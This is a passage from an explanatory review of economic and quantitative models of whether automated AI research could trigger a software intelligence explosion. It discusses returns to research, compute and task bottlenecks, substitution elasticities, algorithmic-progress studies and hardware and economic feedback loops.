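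Forethought expects new capabilities to raise r. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence in research might be extremely high, but add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. A measure based on intelligence would put that slower growth in the numerator, which would lower r. Neither argument gives a value for r, because there is no agreed way to convert intelligence into research effort.

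### Why λ comes out above one

Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario uses a λ of 1.40, the average of three central estimates from Ho and Whitfill. But Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above one unrealistic.

The value is probably so high because a single growth rate for each field determines only the ratio of λ to β. In the 2024 study, the median λ for computer vision was 1.41, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.29 to 6.02. Erdil and colleagues' prior had a median of 1 and an interval from 0.08 to 12.7. The data narrowed that range, but the result is still consistent with severe crowding, no crowding or the opposite of crowding. An average of such medians is therefore weak evidence against the usual assumption that λ is below 1, and acceleration dates that depend on λ − β are correspondingly uncertain.

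Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is reliable even if the separate exponents are not. This is reasonable when efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, but most AI fields are young and have grown quickly. Erdil and colleagues also show that dividing growth rates works best when λ is large and can mislead when it is small. In chess, where the data were good enough to measure λ directly, λ was 0.39 and the ratio of growth rates was almost three times too high. If crowding in other AI fields is as severe as it seems to be in chess, the values of r for these fields could also be too high.

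### Experiments that could settle more

More statistical analysis of the same historical data will probably not remove these doubts. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Randomizing the budgets would separate the effect of compute from that of labour, which is not possible with the historical data.

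Another experiment would vary algorithms and training data independently to find out how much software progress comes from better data. If most of the progress comes from data, a software intelligence explosion might be less likely, though AI systems could also improve data by filtering it or generating new problems. A third would test whether algorithms found in small training runs also work in large ones. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those reports would replace the single OpenAI budget that the elasticity of 0.67 is based on. Experiments at the largest scale would need as much compute as a leading company's biggest training run, so very few organisations could run them.

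## Can scarce compute or tasks left to humans stop the acceleration?

Ho and Whitfill corrected r for fixed compute by assuming that the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute would stay at 0.67, but abundant AI labour could raise or lower it. As AI researchers multiply, compute will matter more if every idea needs its own experiment, and less if careful thought can replace some experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

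Economists describe both possibilities with a single formula, the constant-elasticity production function. If L is research labour and C is now the compute available for experiments, research effort is

E = [wL^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w)C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight w, between zero and one, sets labour's initial importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one, in which case the scarcer input limits output. When σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. When σ is one, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas product L^w C^(1−w), in which the elasticity of output with respect to each input is constant. The correction to r assumed this case.

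Suppose the weights are equal, labour L and compute C both start at one, and compute stays fixed. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to E = 2/(1/L + 1/C). As labour grows, 1/L approaches zero and E approaches 2, so unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
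| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no limit |

For any σ below one, adding labour can multiply research effort by at most 1/(1 − w) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where 1 − w is compute's weight. This ceiling falls as compute's weight rises. With a weight of two thirds, the ceiling is 1.5-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 7.6-fold at 0.83.

Software quality can still rise without limit when research effort has a ceiling, but it can't accelerate for long. Once effort stops rising, the AI workforce makes progress like a human staff of constant size, and the feedback exponent falls to 1 − β. Acceleration ends well before that, because it requires the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour to stay above 1/r. With equal weights this elasticity starts at 1/2, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If r is 3 and λ is 1, acceleration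 ends after one doubling of AI labour when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.83 it lasts for five doublings, but by then software is improving only a third faster than at the start.

### Weak links in research

The same formula can combine research tasks instead of labour and compute. Aghion, Jones and Jones used it in 2017 to combine tasks across the whole economy. If σ between tasks is below one, the tasks machines can do become cheap as machines improve, while the remaining tasks take up a growing share of costs and determine how fast output grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli explains that this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

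In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the argument to individual research fields. (He wrote the 2017 paper with Charles Jones, whose law of motion the growth models use.) He models how much faster a field with a fixed research budget would progress if AI improved. The speedup depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly tasks hold each other back. In his main example, σ is 0.5 and a third of research spending goes to machines, which is roughly the share that official statistics give for everything other than labour.

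| Change in AI | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity at half of the tasks machines now do | 1.44 times |
| Infinite productivity at all the tasks machines now do | 2.25 times |
| The same, and machines take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, and machines take over half of human tasks | 9 times |
| The same, and machines take over 90 per cent of human tasks | 225 times |

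The 9-fold figure follows from his formula, and he gives the others himself. However intelligent AI becomes, it can't speed up progress tenfold until it takes over slightly more than half of human researchers' work. Automating more tasks without improving the machines also has a limited effect. If machines start with half of the tasks and take over the rest at their present average productivity, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25.

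Jones bases the value of 0.5 on his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared teams of researchers and inventors across hundreds of fields. That study varied the people on a team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. He also notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one task does little for a field. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that can do most tasks, and Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

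His speed-ups also apply only at the moment AI improves, before the easier discoveries run out. The model has no feedback loop in which a field's progress improves the AI itself.

### When AI does a fixed share of the research

With σ equal to one, tasks left to humans weaken the loop without putting a ceiling on research effort. Suppose AI permanently does a share f of the research and everything else stays constant. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, the Cobb–Douglas product makes research effort grow as A^f. Putting this into Jones's law gives

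dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λf)

Progress accelerates when λf exceeds β, or equivalently when f × r exceeds one. At an r of 1.39, AI has to account for at least 72 per cent of research. For Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for AI, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, the required share falls from 83 to 53 per cent.

The share f covers all research inputs, including compute for experiments. If experiments account for two thirds of research effort, a laboratory in which AI does 90 per cent of the researchers' work has an f of only 0.3, and r would have to exceed 3.3. Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three, which corresponds to the case in which AI does all of the labour and f is about a third.

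### A human share that keeps shrinking

If σ is below one, any fixed share of tasks left to humans eventually limits progress. But the share that AI can do has been rising, and if it keeps rising, human tasks may never become the limit.

Suppose people still have to do a fraction h of research tasks, while AI does the others instantly. The human researchers can then concentrate on what remains. Tadepalli shows that research effort can reach at most

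L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers. At a σ of 0.5, the maximum is 100 times what people could do without AI when they are left with 10 per cent of the tasks, and 10,000 times when they are left with 1 per cent.

In this model, each 1 per cent rise in software quality reduces the human fraction by μ per cent. The ceiling therefore rises with A, and it rises fast enough for progress to accelerate if

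λμ > (1 − σ)β

With r at 1.39, the acceleration continues only if each doubling of A removes at least 8 per cent of the remaining human tasks when σ is 0.83, 22 per cent when σ is 0.5 and 39 per cent when σ is zero. AI never has to automate the last task, even when tasks are perfect complements, as long as the human share declines fast enough.

The ideal data for testing whether the share is falling that fast would be a list of AI research tasks with the date on which AI mastered each one. Anthropic has rated the automation of 378 kinds of task in its own research but published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to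 software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60 per cent of the hours of work that only humans could do before.

On these figures, with a σ of 0.61, the human share is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as the condition requires. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. If σ were zero and the other central estimates stayed the same, the ratio would be about 1.35, so the condition would still be met.

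The calculation depends heavily on task length being a good guide to what AI can do. METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, and some short tasks may be among the last that AI masters, such as judging whether a surprising result deserves a month of a laboratory's compute. The calculation also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all the remaining tasks. If people always had to do 5 per cent of tasks, research effort could never exceed 400 times the human-only level at a σ of 0.5. Chan and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

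Removing the limit on tasks isn't enough by itself, because a fixed amount of AI labour would be spread over more and more tasks. AI labour also has to become cheaper quickly, and it is less certain that this condition holds. Tadepalli puts the corresponding ratio at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that drew each input at random from a range of plausible values, though Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could hold back research even after AI does all the thinking.

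### What AI companies' spending implies about σ

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ between labour and research compute from companies' choices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can replace researchers with compute will use more compute per employee. If the company minimises its costs, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises for each 1 per cent rise in the relative price of labour.

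The data are 27 yearly observations, running to 2024, from DeepMind (starting in 2014), OpenAI (2016), Anthropic (2022) and DeepSeek (2023). Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute was what cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers.

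They then estimated σ in two ways. The raw-compute version counts all research compute as one input, whatever the size of the experiments. The frontier-experiments version assumes that a useful experiment must grow with the company's largest training runs, so the input is research compute divided by training compute. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
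|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| All data, different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 makes labour and compute strong substitutes, so abundant AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and frontier experiments perfect complements, so more AI researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

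Both results come from the same history, in which companies spent a falling share of their money on staff. In the raw-compute version, compute became cheaper and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as would happen if they were replacing labour with compute. In the frontier-experiments version, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace experiments.

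Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate for that version badly wrong. The one-third ratio came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, it would not bias the estimates, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be biased.

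The raw-compute estimate is also uncertain. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, slightly on the complement side of the threshold. This may matter little in practice, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300 times the starting effort. Companies also had reasons to scale up compute that were unrelated to its price relative to wages, which could make the two inputs look more substitutable than they are. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this using differences in local wages and got similar results, but the correction is hard to assess with only 27 observations.

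### Why better algorithms do not buy more frontier experiments

In the frontier-experiments version, software progress doesn't solve the compute problem on its own, because it makes the largest training run more efficient along with the experiments. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 10 units of compute and it has 30 units for research, enough for three full-size experiments. Its researchers then double the efficiency of training. The 30 units can now do what used to take 60, but the largest run, still using 10 units, does what used to take 20. The company can therefore still run only three full-size experiments. It can repeat its earlier experiments with half the compute, but those no longer show what works at the new frontier.

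If hardware is fixed, the number of frontier experiments stays constant, and a σ below one caps research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They find this implausible, because a constant staff of human researchers could produce an explosion under the same condition.

The company could free some compute by making its largest runs smaller, but only once. Using small runs to learn about large ones is more promising. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier would raise the limit set by compute but not remove it, so AI researchers would have to keep improving the multiplier. If labour and experiments are close to perfect complements and r is 1.39, each doubling of software quality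 has to increase the number of informative experiments by at least 65 per cent for progress to accelerate. No published measurement shows how fast that number has been rising.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Compute could also limit progress when a company puts its discoveries to use. According to an earlier estimate, the training of language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which discoveries had produced that gain.

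They trained small language models, removed or reversed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but testing all the improvements together showed a gain of only 7.9-fold, because they partly duplicate each other. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test still left the total below 100-fold.

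Most of the missing gains seem to come from discoveries that are worth more in larger training runs. The main one is the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 training budgets and got the following breakdown.

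| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements worth about the same at any size | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the top two rows account for 88 per cent of the total. For a very small model trained with 10^16 arithmetic operations, the same years of research may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over a decade.

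This affects the estimates of r. When a discovery improves efficiency more at larger scale, growing compute budgets can make software appear to improve every year even if nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large modern models with two baselines. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A growth rate of A estimated while compute was rising may therefore overstate what the same researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

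The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 352-fold figure extends their trend to far larger training runs. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change that figure a lot. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023 and doesn't cover reasoning models or the reinforcement learning used to train them.

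Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what such gains could mean for an intelligence explosion. Analysts usually assume that capability equals software quality times training compute, A × T. Suppose it is instead

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With training compute fixed at 100 units, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to a million adds nothing more. If the company then doubles its compute to 200 units, capability quadruples, because the larger run can use algorithms that already exist. An analyst who assumed A × T would attribute one of those two doublings to new software. Automated researchers could therefore discover much better algorithms and still have to wait for the chips to use them, unless the company's revenue paid for new chips quickly.

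### Would AI researchers find a way around the shortage?

Past progress in algorithms may be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because budgets kept growing. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than anyone could buy, which they could not have tested, or to perfect methods for small runs that companies would soon abandon. If compute stopped growing, both human and AI researchers could work on getting more from small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

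In that case, I. J. Good's loop could continue on fixed hardware, but nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found. Gundlach and colleagues measured modest gains at small scale, but this is only weak evidence that there are few, because the researchers who made those improvements were mostly aiming at larger models.

Another reply is that experiments do not have to be large. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that further research could plausibly improve this extrapolation. More labour can also save compute. Whitfill and Wu mention that researchers could design and select experiments more carefully, which would let a laboratory skip runs unlikely to teach it anything. Some improvements, such as making a finished model run faster, need no frontier experiments.

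The history of the Transformer supports both sides. Its advantage was modest at small sizes, so a single small test would have missed most of its value. If AI researchers judged ideas by one such test, they might discard the next Transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage grows with size by comparing only small models of several sizes and following the trend. An automated laboratory could do the same for thousands of ideas.

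But such trends can mislead. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used a series of training runs to work out how to divide compute between model size and data. Later work found that their rule was wrong, partly because the runs were too small. The corrected rule, from 2022, is the better balance in the table. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that companies following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets. One mistake of this size would not stop an explosion, but errors could accumulate if AI researchers built each new method on extrapolations from the last without the compute to check them at full size.

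### Data as a bottleneck

Training data may run short even if compute does not. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Forethought replies that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which already means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. If that trend continued, an explosion would not need a growing supply of data. The reply is sound if past gains came from better algorithms, but weaker if they came from collecting better data with ever larger budgets, which a company could not count on during a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They add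 that filtering text for the first stage of training was probably a one-time gain, while AI systems might help create the practice problems used later in training.

In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology and other fields that depend on slow physical tests offer far less feedback. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to confine an acceleration to certain fields than to prevent one.

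### An experiment that would measure σ

AI companies could estimate σ much better than outsiders can from prices. Ho and Whitfill propose randomizing only compute budgets, but Cunningham and colleagues would also randomize how much labour each research team gets. Doubling both a team's labour and its compute would make it work 2^λ times as fast, which would reveal λ. Increasing only one input for other teams would show how much each input matters and how easily one replaces the other.

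The changes would have to be large to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights and λ at one, doubling labour alone raises the pace by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is one and 46 per cent if it is two. Ordinary differences between teams would hide gaps that small. Ten times the labour raises the pace 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold respectively, which would be much easier to tell apart.

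Hiring ten times as many people for a trial would be very expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which a company can multiply at will. This would also test the kind of labour that matters for an intelligence explosion, although today's agents may run out of ideas for reasons unrelated to compute. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress if their staff, their compute or both were doubled. Managers would have to judge their own teams very accurately to distinguish a gain of 33 per cent from one of 46 per cent.

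To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, a company would also have to repeat the trial with models of different sizes. If teams working on larger models needed proportionally more compute to make the same progress, the frontier-experiments version would be closer to the truth, and AI labour could do little to replace the missing chips.

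## What changes when hardware and the wider economy join the loop?

Even if AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips, they may be able to design better ones, and AI products can earn the money to buy more. Models of software progress on fixed hardware leave out both possibilities. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a model of the whole economy. Software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy each have their own returns to research, and progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips let a company run more AI researchers, and better software then lets the same chips run more AI chip designers.

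### Two kinds of research that fade alone

A simplified illustration with two sectors shows how this changes the threshold. Let S be software quality and H hardware quality, the computing power that a dollar's worth of chips provides. The budget for chips is constant, AI does all the research in both fields, and every improvement takes effect at once. The AI workforce is then proportional to SH, and Jones's law gives two growth rates:

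(dS/dt)/S = k₁(SH)^λ S^(−β₁)

(dH/dt)/H = k₂(SH)^λ H^(−β₂)

The returns to research are λ/β₁ for software and λ/β₂ for hardware. To find the threshold, suppose that both growth rates, g_S and g_H, are constant. The workforce grows at the rate g_S + g_H, so the growth rate of software stays constant only if λ(g_S + g_H) equals β₁g_S. Rearranging this, and doing the same for hardware, gives

g_S = r(software) × (g_S + g_H)

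g_H = r(hardware) × (g_S + g_H)

Adding the two lines shows that steady growth requires the two returns to sum to one. Progress eventually accelerates if

r(software) + r(hardware) > 1

If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. But each doubling of the AI workforce eventually produces 0.7 doublings of software quality and 0.5 doublings of hardware quality, which together enlarge the workforce by 1.2 doublings.

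The acceleration may not show up in early measurements of software progress. In an example with λ = 0.7, software initially doubles every six months and hardware quality every two years. If hardware were fixed, software's doubling time would rise to 20 months after five and a half years. With both loops running, it still rises for the first nine months, to 6.4 months, because chips improve too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of software research. Hardware research then speeds up enough to reverse the trend. Software's doubling time is down to 3.3 months three and a half years from the start, and the singularity arrives two years later.

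### The eigenvalue condition

With more sectors, the separate effects go into a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one stock's rate of change rises when the level of another stock, or of the same one, rises by 1 per cent. In the example, with λ at 0.7, the matrix is

| | Software quality 1% higher | Hardware quality 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in dS/dt | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Rise in dH/dt | 0.7% | 0.3% |

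If software quality rises by 1 per cent and hardware quality by 0.75 per cent, dS/dt rises by 1.23 per cent and dH/dt by 0.93 per cent. Each increase is 1.23 times the increase in the corresponding level. This common multiple is called an eigenvalue of the matrix, and the largest eigenvalue is the dominant one. Davidson and colleagues proved that growth is explosive, meaning superexponential, when the dominant eigenvalue is above one, as Cunningham and colleagues explain.

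The eigenvalue in the example is above one even though every entry in the matrix is below one. With only one accumulating stock, the matrix has a single entry, which is the total strength of that stock's feedback loops. In the two-sector case, the eigenvalue passes one exactly when the two returns to research sum to one.

### Automating part of the research

If AI does only a share f of the research in a field, that field's r counts only in proportion to f, as it did for software alone. The condition becomes

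f(software) × r(software) + f(hardware) × r(hardware) > 1

With returns of 0.7 in software and 0.5 in hardware, AI would have to do 83 per cent of the research in each field. If it did all the software research, it would need to do only 60 per cent of the hardware research.

The required share could be much smaller, because measured returns to hardware research are unusually high. Davidson's earlier estimate for graphics chips was about 5. With that value and fully automated software research at an r of 0.7, the required share of hardware research drops to 6 per cent. Automating a small part of chip design could therefore accelerate progress more than automating a share of software research several times as large.

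This conclusion depends on past hardware returns continuing. It also attributes the gains to research effort, although chipmakers were spending heavily on factories and equipment at the same time.

### When output pays for more research

AI companies also do not have a fixed budget for chips. More capable systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a compact model of this loop in which output is

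Y = AK^d

where A is now the technology of the whole economy and K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings and computers. Once AI can replace human workers, investors can add labour by buying computers, so labour becomes another form of capital. The exponent d is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise by 1 per cent.

Suppose the economy invests a fixed share of output in capital and another in research. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output and technology grows r times as fast. The growth rate of output is then (r + d) times itself, which is possible only if r + d equals one. Growth accelerates when

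r + d > 1

This has the same form as the two-sector condition, with capital in place of the second technology. For the United States economy, r is about 0.32, so d must be above 0.68 for r + d to exceed 1. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling every machine, building and worker should double output, which would make d equal to 1 and r + d equal to 1.32. Today investment cannot buy more people, so d is only about 0.3, the exponent on capital in their model. Even if output could buy research without limit, r + d would be 0.62, and growth would fade unless the population grew.

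A singularity can therefore occur even though research returns are far below one. When d is one, capital accumulation alone keeps growth exponential, because twice the output pays for twice the capital. Any steady improvement in technology then raises the growth rate, no matter how much harder each discovery is than the last.

Very fast growth does not even require research. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy that never improves its technology but can build digital workers. They define explosive growth as an increase of more than 30 per cent a year in world output, which would double it about every two years and eight months. Reaching this rate requires each digital worker to cost no more than

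$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on the chip prices of the time and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. A brain estimate ten times higher would raise the cost to $150,000 and make explosive growth unlikely at those prices.

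The estimate also assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency, and it omits the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots for work such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each. Hardware prices, however, had been halving about every two and a half years. Even if the figures are right, this model produces fast exponential growth rather than a singularity.

### Three feedback channels

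Cunningham and colleagues combine the software and economic loops in one condition. Their model has five accumulating stocks: software quality, training compute, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. It needs these elasticities, some of which are grouped here to shorten the formula:

- a, the response of software improvement to AI capability;
- c, the response of capability to software quality;
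- y, the response of economic output to capability;
- t, the combined response of capability to training compute and data;
- e, the combined response of software improvement to compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

Growth accelerates when

ac/β + yt + cye/β > 1

The first term is the core software loop. In the second term, capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data that make the next systems more capable. This term does not depend on software research, so if it were above one, money and chips could sustain an acceleration by themselves. In the third term, output pays for more research compute. Dividing by β in the first and third terms converts a lasting rise in research into the eventual rise in software quality.

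The condition assumes that β is positive and that data and each kind of compute grow in proportion to the output that funds them. If AI has no effect on output, y is zero and only the software loop remains.

A small y can be enough to cross the threshold. In the earlier example, where the software loop alone was too weak, β was 0.7, a was 0.5 and c was 1.2, so the first term is 0.86. Suppose also that t is 1.2 and e is 0.3. The total then passes one if a 1 per cent gain in capability raises output by more than about 0.083 per cent. These values are invented. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the full condition as future work.

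Output in this model can mean either world output or one company's revenue. A single AI company can use higher revenue to buy more chips without raising their price much, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors rather than customers finance most of their spending. For a company, the relevant elasticity is therefore how much more money it can raise when its systems improve, and nobody has a credible estimate of that.

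### How little automation would be enough?

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their model, reports that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. A simplified version of the calculation shows how the threshold could be so low. It assumes that labour receives 60 per cent of income and that the returns to research are 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. Each weight in the table is the percentage that a sector would eventually add to the AI workforce if it were fully automated and received 1 per cent more AI labour.

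| Sector | Weight | 13.3% automated everywhere | Software fully automated, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Research outside computing | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Total | 7.53 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The weight for research outside computing is larger than its return of 0.32 because higher productivity also increases ordinary capital, which raises output again. The total reaches one when AI does 13.3 per cent (1/7.53) of the tasks in every sector. Two thirds of the feedback at that point comes from hardware research, so the low threshold depends mostly on the estimate of 5 for the return to that research. If that return were 1, the threshold would be 28 per cent.

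The effects of automation stay small until the economy is near the threshold. In the simplified version, with 5 per cent of tasks automated, each 1 per cent of extra labour adds another 0.38 per cent through the feedback loops, which adds another 0.14 per cent, and so on, for a total of only 1.6 per cent. As automation increases, each round adds more and the total rises ever more steeply.

| Share of tasks automated in every sector | Long-run growth compared with no automation |
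|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 12% | 9 times |

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth doubles when AI does 8 per cent of tasks, which is already most of the way to the threshold for explosive growth. Economic statistics could therefore look fairly ordinary shortly before growth exploded. They would look equally ordinary if automation stopped at 5 per cent, so the modest effects so far are poor evidence for or against a coming explosion.

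### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors, and output reached a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. They write in their column that the world's AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the compute needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. They took estimates of returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from earlier work on language models.

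The right-hand column of the first table suggests why 5 per cent matters so much. With an r of 1, software research alone is at the threshold. The other sectors add 0.33, three quarters of it from hardware. If the r for software were 0.7, the total would be only 1.03. Growth would still be explosive, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a singularity can be many decades away when feedback is that close to the threshold. The six-year date therefore depends on both the strength of the loops and the fast starting pace of AI progress.

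Counting compute for experiments as an input to research could reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 0.96 for OpenAI when labour supplied a third of research effort and compute two thirds. With those figures, the total in the simplified calculation falls from 1.33 to 0.85, so progress would eventually fade. But raising automation outside software from 5 to 6.4 per cent would bring the total back to one, because better chips and higher output also provide more compute for experiments. If the high returns to chip research are real, a shortage of compute is therefore a weaker objection here than in models with fixed hardware.

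Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year simulation as an illustration that leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes that abundant AI labour can partly make up for the tasks left to people. If tasks are complements, those left to people can make the explosion fade. They find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this, as in Tadepalli's model of research tasks. It would not be enough if automation outside software stayed at 5 per cent.

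### Land, energy and saving

The economic loop depends on d staying high, but some inputs cannot be accumulated. If output also depends on land, doubling the machines and AI workers on the same land less than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must eventually stop growth, and ask whether this would happen before growth reached 30 per cent a year.

They calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and other urban uses cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. On these figures, output could rise roughly a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. That would take just under 18 years at 30 per cent growth a year, so there is room for a period of explosive growth.

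That argument shows only that the resources exist. Collecting most of the sunlight or building on most of the land would require enormous construction, and costs would rise long before either ran out. The argument also does not test whether d stays above 0.68 as land and energy become scarcer. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a 40 per cent chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times as fast, based on how many had appeared in past accelerations. They counted only one, the slowdown of population growth, so the figure is little more than a guess. They concluded that scarce inputs were "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

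People might also save less if they expected to be much richer soon, which would leave less money for chips. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of AI with outcomes that range from a modest speed-up to infinite output in finite time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an earlier version of that review for the opposite possibility, that AI could make investment more profitable and concentrate wealth among people who save much of their income. There is no reliable estimate of either effect, but the cost formula suggests how much saving matters. If the saving rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the maximum cost of each digital worker would fall from $15,000 to $5,600. Hardware prices would make up the difference in under four years if they kept falling at their historical rate.

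### Regulation and human oversight

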